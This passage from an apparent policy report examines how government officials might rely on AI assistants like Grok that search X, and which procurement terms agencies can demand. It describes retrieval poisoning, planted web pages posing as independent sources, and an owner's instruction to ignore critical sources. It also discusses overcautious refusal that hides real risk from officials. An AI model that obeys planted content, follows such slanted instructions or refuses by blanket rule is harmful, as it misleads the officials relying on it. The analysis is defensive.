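An agency could make its assistant refuse, or state low confidence, whenever all the support for a claim comes from one platform. The rule is easy to program and hard to evade, since a coordinated account can't change where a post on X came from. But *PRA-RAG* (2026) notes that a system can reduce its attack success rate just by refusing everything, and therefore also requires a minimum level of accuracy. An assistant that searched only X would trigger the rule on every question, and officials would soon ignore the warning. The rule should at least exempt questions that a ministry's own post can answer, such as whether it has announced a curfew.

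Leaving the decision to the model is less reliable. Metales and colleagues invented false claims and let models answer "unsure" about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" to 89 per cent of the claims after one report. It accepted 59 per cent after three identical copies, and all of them after three reports in different words. When a note was added explaining that three copies came from one story, it answered "unsure" every time. The model could lower its confidence appropriately, but someone else had to identify the common origin. When it had to choose between true and false, the same note led it to reject every claim about invented people, including the true ones.

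A refusal can also lead to a bad decision. On the earlier figures, the probability of a mutiny after three unanimous posts is 11 per cent, which is more than enough to justify moving staff out of the port city. An assistant that refused to answer would hide that risk from the official. A better answer would say that three accounts on X report a mutiny, that their reports may share an origin, and that no other source has confirmed it.

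### Adding a source outside the feed

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that instructions to the model can't supply evidence the retriever never found. Grouping and voting can't supply it either. If the posts are one-sided, the assistant or the official has to look for evidence in other sources.

Suppose the official telephones a clerk at a hotel opposite the barracks. The clerk would report armed soldiers in the road with probability 0.5 if there were a mutiny and 0.05 if there weren't, so a report of soldiers has a likelihood ratio of 10. Ten unanimous posts that may come from a campaign leave the probability of a mutiny at 1.6 per cent (odds of about 0.016). The clerk's report multiplies these odds by 10, which raises the probability to about 14 per cent. Unanimous posts alone can raise it to at most 11 per cent, with three accounts.

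| Posts, all reporting a mutiny | Before the call | Clerk reports soldiers | Clerk reports no soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 56% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 14% | 0.8% |

With ten posts, the call can change the decision, because a report of soldiers raises the probability above the 5 per cent threshold for moving staff. With three posts, the staff should move regardless of what the clerk says, but the call would still matter if the official were deciding whether to recognise the mutineers.

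These figures assume that the clerk looked out of the window rather than checking X. Suppose the official instead consults a news site that is otherwise as reliable as the clerk but has a 30 per cent chance of repeating the posts. The site would report a mutiny with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65, if the mutiny were real and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.335, if it weren't. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 1.9, and the site's report raises the probability of a mutiny after ten posts to only 3 per cent.

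Such copying is common. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy from another outlet, and their detector would have missed rewrites. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) suggests asking where each source's evidence for a claim originated. Two articles that paraphrase the same post count as one source, while an article whose reporter also called the hotel counts separately. This is a good question for an assistant to ask, but articles often don't contain the answer.

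The open web also contains planted pages. Audits of assistants that search it are hard to compare, because Alyukov et al. and Chen et al. counted only answers that endorsed a false or planted claim, while Guerra et al. counted any appearance of their planted page. Endorsement rates are more useful to an official, and they vary widely between models.

Attackers can also fake the outside sources that are meant to remedy reliance on X. In one of the attacks they tested, Chen and colleagues planted a brief from an apparent institution, a forum thread and a news article, which all recommended the same product without mentioning one another. These would look to an official like three outside sources, and Gemini 3 Flash usually endorsed the product. None of these audits tested an assistant that could search only X on the same questions, so they don't show how much safer the open web is. The best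 outside source is one that the people behind the posts can't easily tamper with, such as a satellite image or a telephone call to someone the embassy already knows.

### Several models reading the same posts

If all three models on GenAI.mil retrieve the same ten posts, the "first, second and third opinion" that the Air Force Personnel Center described would all rest on the same evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model family or a retrieval collection may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

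A second reading can still catch some mistakes. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the posts are false, in which case every model repeats them. If the posts are true, each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading them. One model would be wrong 28 per cent of the time, and a majority of three about 22 per cent of the time. Adding more models could never reduce this below 20 per cent.

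A model from another company would also be free of Grok's system prompt and training. If xAI had instructed Grok to ignore certain sources, giving the same posts to a second model might reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal posts that X's search had left out. Some models are also better at detecting coordination, so differing answers are a good reason to open the links.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts the defences by the stage at which they act, such as reranking or generation. The table below sorts the safeguards by fault instead. "Warns" means the official learns of a possible problem but gets no new evidence about the mutiny.

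| Fault | Grouping by origin | Separate answers | Reliability weighting | One-platform warning | Outside source | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses don't post | No | No | No | Warns | Yes, if it can reach them | No |
| X's ranking leaves out posts | No | No | No | Warns | Yes | No |
| xAI changes Grok's instructions | No | No | No | No | Partly, by contradicting the answer | Yes |
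| Many people repeat one post | Yes, if it detects the copies | No | Partly | Warns | Yes, unless it copied too | No |
| A few planted posts among many honest ones | Partly | Yes | Partly | Warns | Yes | Partly |
| One campaign fills most of the top ten | Only if the posts resemble one another | No | No, and it may help the campaign | Warns | Yes, if the campaign can't reach it | Partly |
| The model misreads the posts | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

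## What buyers in government can require

An agency can check which posts an assistant read only if the company records them and shares the records, so the terms the agency sets when it buys matter a lot. American officials have examined Grok several times, but the public knows the results only from what people told reporters.

### What the reviews of Grok found

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) relies mostly on anonymous sources. According to them, the National Security Agency ran a classified review of language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Claude. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because it was hard to trace the data xAI had trained it on. By February 2026, a team at the General Services Administration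 had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety failures. The team said these reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok did what users asked too readily when nothing else restrained it.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said that recent tests found it more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning". The Journal explains this as bad data corrupting "the underlying data sets", which sounds like tampering with training data rather than retrieval poisoning. The wording is vague enough that the reviewers may have meant either, and a model could resist one but not the other. The public evidence on planted pages doesn't show that Grok is the most vulnerable model, since two Gemini models did worse in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

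The government hasn't published its tests, so outsiders can't tell which version of Grok the reviewers used or how large the difference was. Statements such as Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* repeat the Journal's report, so they don't confirm it.

Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, told the Journal that the agency rigorously evaluates such models, had followed its procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule". A Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying it. Neither is quoted mentioning data poisoning. xAI did not comment. The Journal also reports that officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, where a readiness to comply may even help.

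Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ten questions and requests on 15 March, with answers due by 30 March. She asked what protected Grok from data poisoning, whether the department had tested it in the usual way, and what the department had done about the concerns of GSA and the NSA. She also requested the agreement that allows Grok on classified systems. No reply appears to be public. She did not ask which documents Grok would search, so the department could answer all ten items without revealing whether Grok uses posts from X.

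### What vendors must disclose

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be politically neutral, and a vendor can show that it is open about any ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt or test results.

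Both principles apply to the model, not to the documents it reads. A neutral model that accurately summarised ten planted posts would arguably comply with both principles. Even the duty to admit uncertainty might not help, because ten posts that agree do not look incomplete or contradictory.

The White House budget office explained how to apply the order that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and tests, user guides, and a way to report bad answers. A vendor could supply all of these without naming any data feed. Agencies may also ask for more, including system prompts, anything that affects the grounding of answers, and features that make the model cite its sources.

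Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance has no question about where data comes from and lets vendors test themselves. The first objection is fair for the compulsory items, but an agency buying Grok could use the optional question about grounding to ask which collections it searches and whether likes affect the order of results. An up-to-date copy of the system prompt would also have exposed the 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, though a copy from the day of purchase would not have.

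The guidance exempts national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work and the command of forces but not those used for routine administration such as payroll. The exemption therefore covers the uses most like the port city case. Vought encourages agencies to apply the guidance to exempt systems where practicable but doesn't require it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

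### Notice of changes

GSA's own contract clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause gives vendors seven days to report a material change that makes the output significantly more biased or less truthful, or weakens the model's safeguards. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that vendors have 72 hours to report a material breach of the clause, and that the clause overrides their own terms of service.

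A seven-day deadline for reporting harmful changes is too long for the duty official. The code behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 was live for 16 hours, so a notice could have arrived almost a week after the fault was fixed. The notice would still help someone reviewing old decisions find which answers dated from those hours. The vendor also has to recognise the change as harmful, and X might not see a new weight for replies as a change to the language model.

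The clause applies to new contracts, and contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing ones. GSA agreed to its Grok deal in September 2025, and the offer runs until March 2027, so a renewal would be the natural time to add these terms. The Pentagon has a separate contract with xAI and would have to negotiate its own terms.

A buyer can also ask to try a new model before the vendor retires the old one. In an early draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer both models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, writes that the final clause still combines notice with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. This would work for a new version of Grok, but it would work for X's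 ranking only if the company also kept the old ranking running.

### Logs and records

Under GSA's draft, an assistant that retrieves documents also had to give "direct links and relevant excerpts" and summarise the steps between question and answer. Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention this requirement, so an agency that wants it should put it in its own order. A useful log would contain the searches the model wrote, a saved copy of every post they returned, in the order returned, and the versions of the model and system prompt.

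One answer is weak evidence that a ranking has changed, but a log of many answers can give stronger evidence. Suppose news organisations usually write 27 per cent of the retrieved posts and a change cuts this to 11 per cent, the shares that Gauthier and colleagues found in X's two feeds. Twenty answers of ten posts each would contain about 54 posts from news organisations before the change and about 22 after it. If the questions were similar, chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large, although the log still wouldn't show what the search had left out.

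The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep records of their decisions, and the Presidential Records Act places a similar duty on the White House. If an American official moved staff because of an assistant's answer, the prompt and the answer would probably count as records. It is less clear whether the posts the answer relied on would count, because the official may have received only links to them.

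GSA's final clause may not fill this gap. According to the Wiley alert, its definition of the government's "data outputs" excludes the vendor's background data and other companies' proprietary data, and posts on X could be either. X's developer rules have also long required customers to delete stored posts once their authors delete them, which conflicts with keeping a record of what an official relied on. An agency should therefore negotiate an explicit right to keep the retrieved posts. It should also export its logs before the contract ends, since the draft clause required vendors to delete government data then.

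### Testing with planted questions

The final clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and other qualities. The draft specified that the government could test the deployed system with its own questions and keep those questions secret. Secrecy matters because a vendor that knew the questions could tune the assistant to answer them.

To test a feed, an agency needs questions whose answers it already knows from other sources. It could ask about a strike that embassy staff saw but few people posted about, to see whether the assistant mistakes a lack of posts for calm. Vought suggests using pairs of prompts to test for political bias, and an agency could also use them to test for bias toward the owner's interests. It might ask whether Starlink was working in a war zone, ask the same about a rival network, and compare both answers with engineers' measurements.

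Testing resistance to coordinated accounts is harder, because an agency that posted false reports of a mutiny on X would mislead the public. It could instead ask the vendor for a test version that adds planted posts to the search results before they reach the model. If such posts would mislead the assistant on 3 per cent of questions, a test of 100 questions would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. This would test how the model handles planted posts, but not whether the search would retrieve them.

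### When either side walks away

GSA's final clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. The executive order requires a vendor that breaks its contract to pay for removing its system, but the clause caps this payment at 25 per cent of the value of the agency's order. For an agency that paid $0.42 for Grok, the cap would be about ten cents. The agency would bear the main cost of leaving, because it would have to retrain staff and rebuild whatever relied on the model.

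The owner of a feed can also cut off access. In 2016 Twitter, which owned about 5 per cent of Dataminr, made the company stop sending alerts to US intelligence agencies. The agencies had been using the service in a trial arranged through In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm. Twitter said its policy had never allowed the sale of its data to governments for surveillance. That was a reasonable position for a platform, but the agencies still lost a source because of a decision by a company they weren't dealing with directly. An agency that buys Grok through a reseller could lose access in the same way.

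SpaceX now sells Grok to the government, so it has less reason to cut the government off. But relations with a supplier can collapse quickly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after the company refused to remove safeguards against the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (SecureWorld, 2026). A federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August. The Pentagon could turn to other models, but no other company can supply a full stream of X's posts.

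A contract can at least require notice before the feed stops. It should also require a visible warning whenever a search of X fails, because Grok can answer fluently without having found any posts.

### What European law adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives data access rights to researchers rather than buyers. Researchers whom regulators have vetted can also apply for internal data to study risks such as harm to elections. X has until January 2027 to carry out the access plan that followed its December 2025 fine, and its court challenge is pending, so it is too early to know how much data researchers will receive.

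These rights could reveal a pattern that no single customer could see, such as X showing few posts from one side of a war. American officials could use these findings too. But studies take months, and the law doesn't entitle a foreign ministry to learn why Grok chose the ten posts it used tonight. A procurement contract could give the ministry that right, because it can cover the search tool and the system prompt of the version that officials use.

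### What these demands cost

Disclosure can help attackers, since an operator who knows how a search ranks posts can write posts to suit it. It is less clear how much it helps, because Yang and colleagues' attack on a reranker worked almost as well without access to its parameters. The risk is also smaller if the vendor discloses the details to the agency in confidence, as GSA's draft allowed, instead of publishing them.

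A model held back 30 days for testing may be out of date soon after it is approved. For drafting personnel forms, the delay may do more harm than the errors that testing would prevent. An agency could release the model for routine work immediately and keep its live search turned off until someone has tested the search.

Demanding terms may also drive vendors away. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and that an industry group still thinks parts of it could keep companies out of the market. With fewer vendors, the government would depend more on those that remained. Civil-liberties groups worry about government pressure on vendors. The clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the term, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for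 Democracy & Technology told Will that an official could use the clause to "force the hand of a vendor". An assistant trained to please its buyer could mislead officials as badly as one that favoured its owner.

Pentagon officials argue that offering several vendors' models already prevents dependence on any one company. This helps in a contract dispute or a bankruptcy, but models that draw on the same posts would share the same errors. The portal may reduce this problem if its models search different collections, but an official could benefit only by knowing which documents each model had searched.
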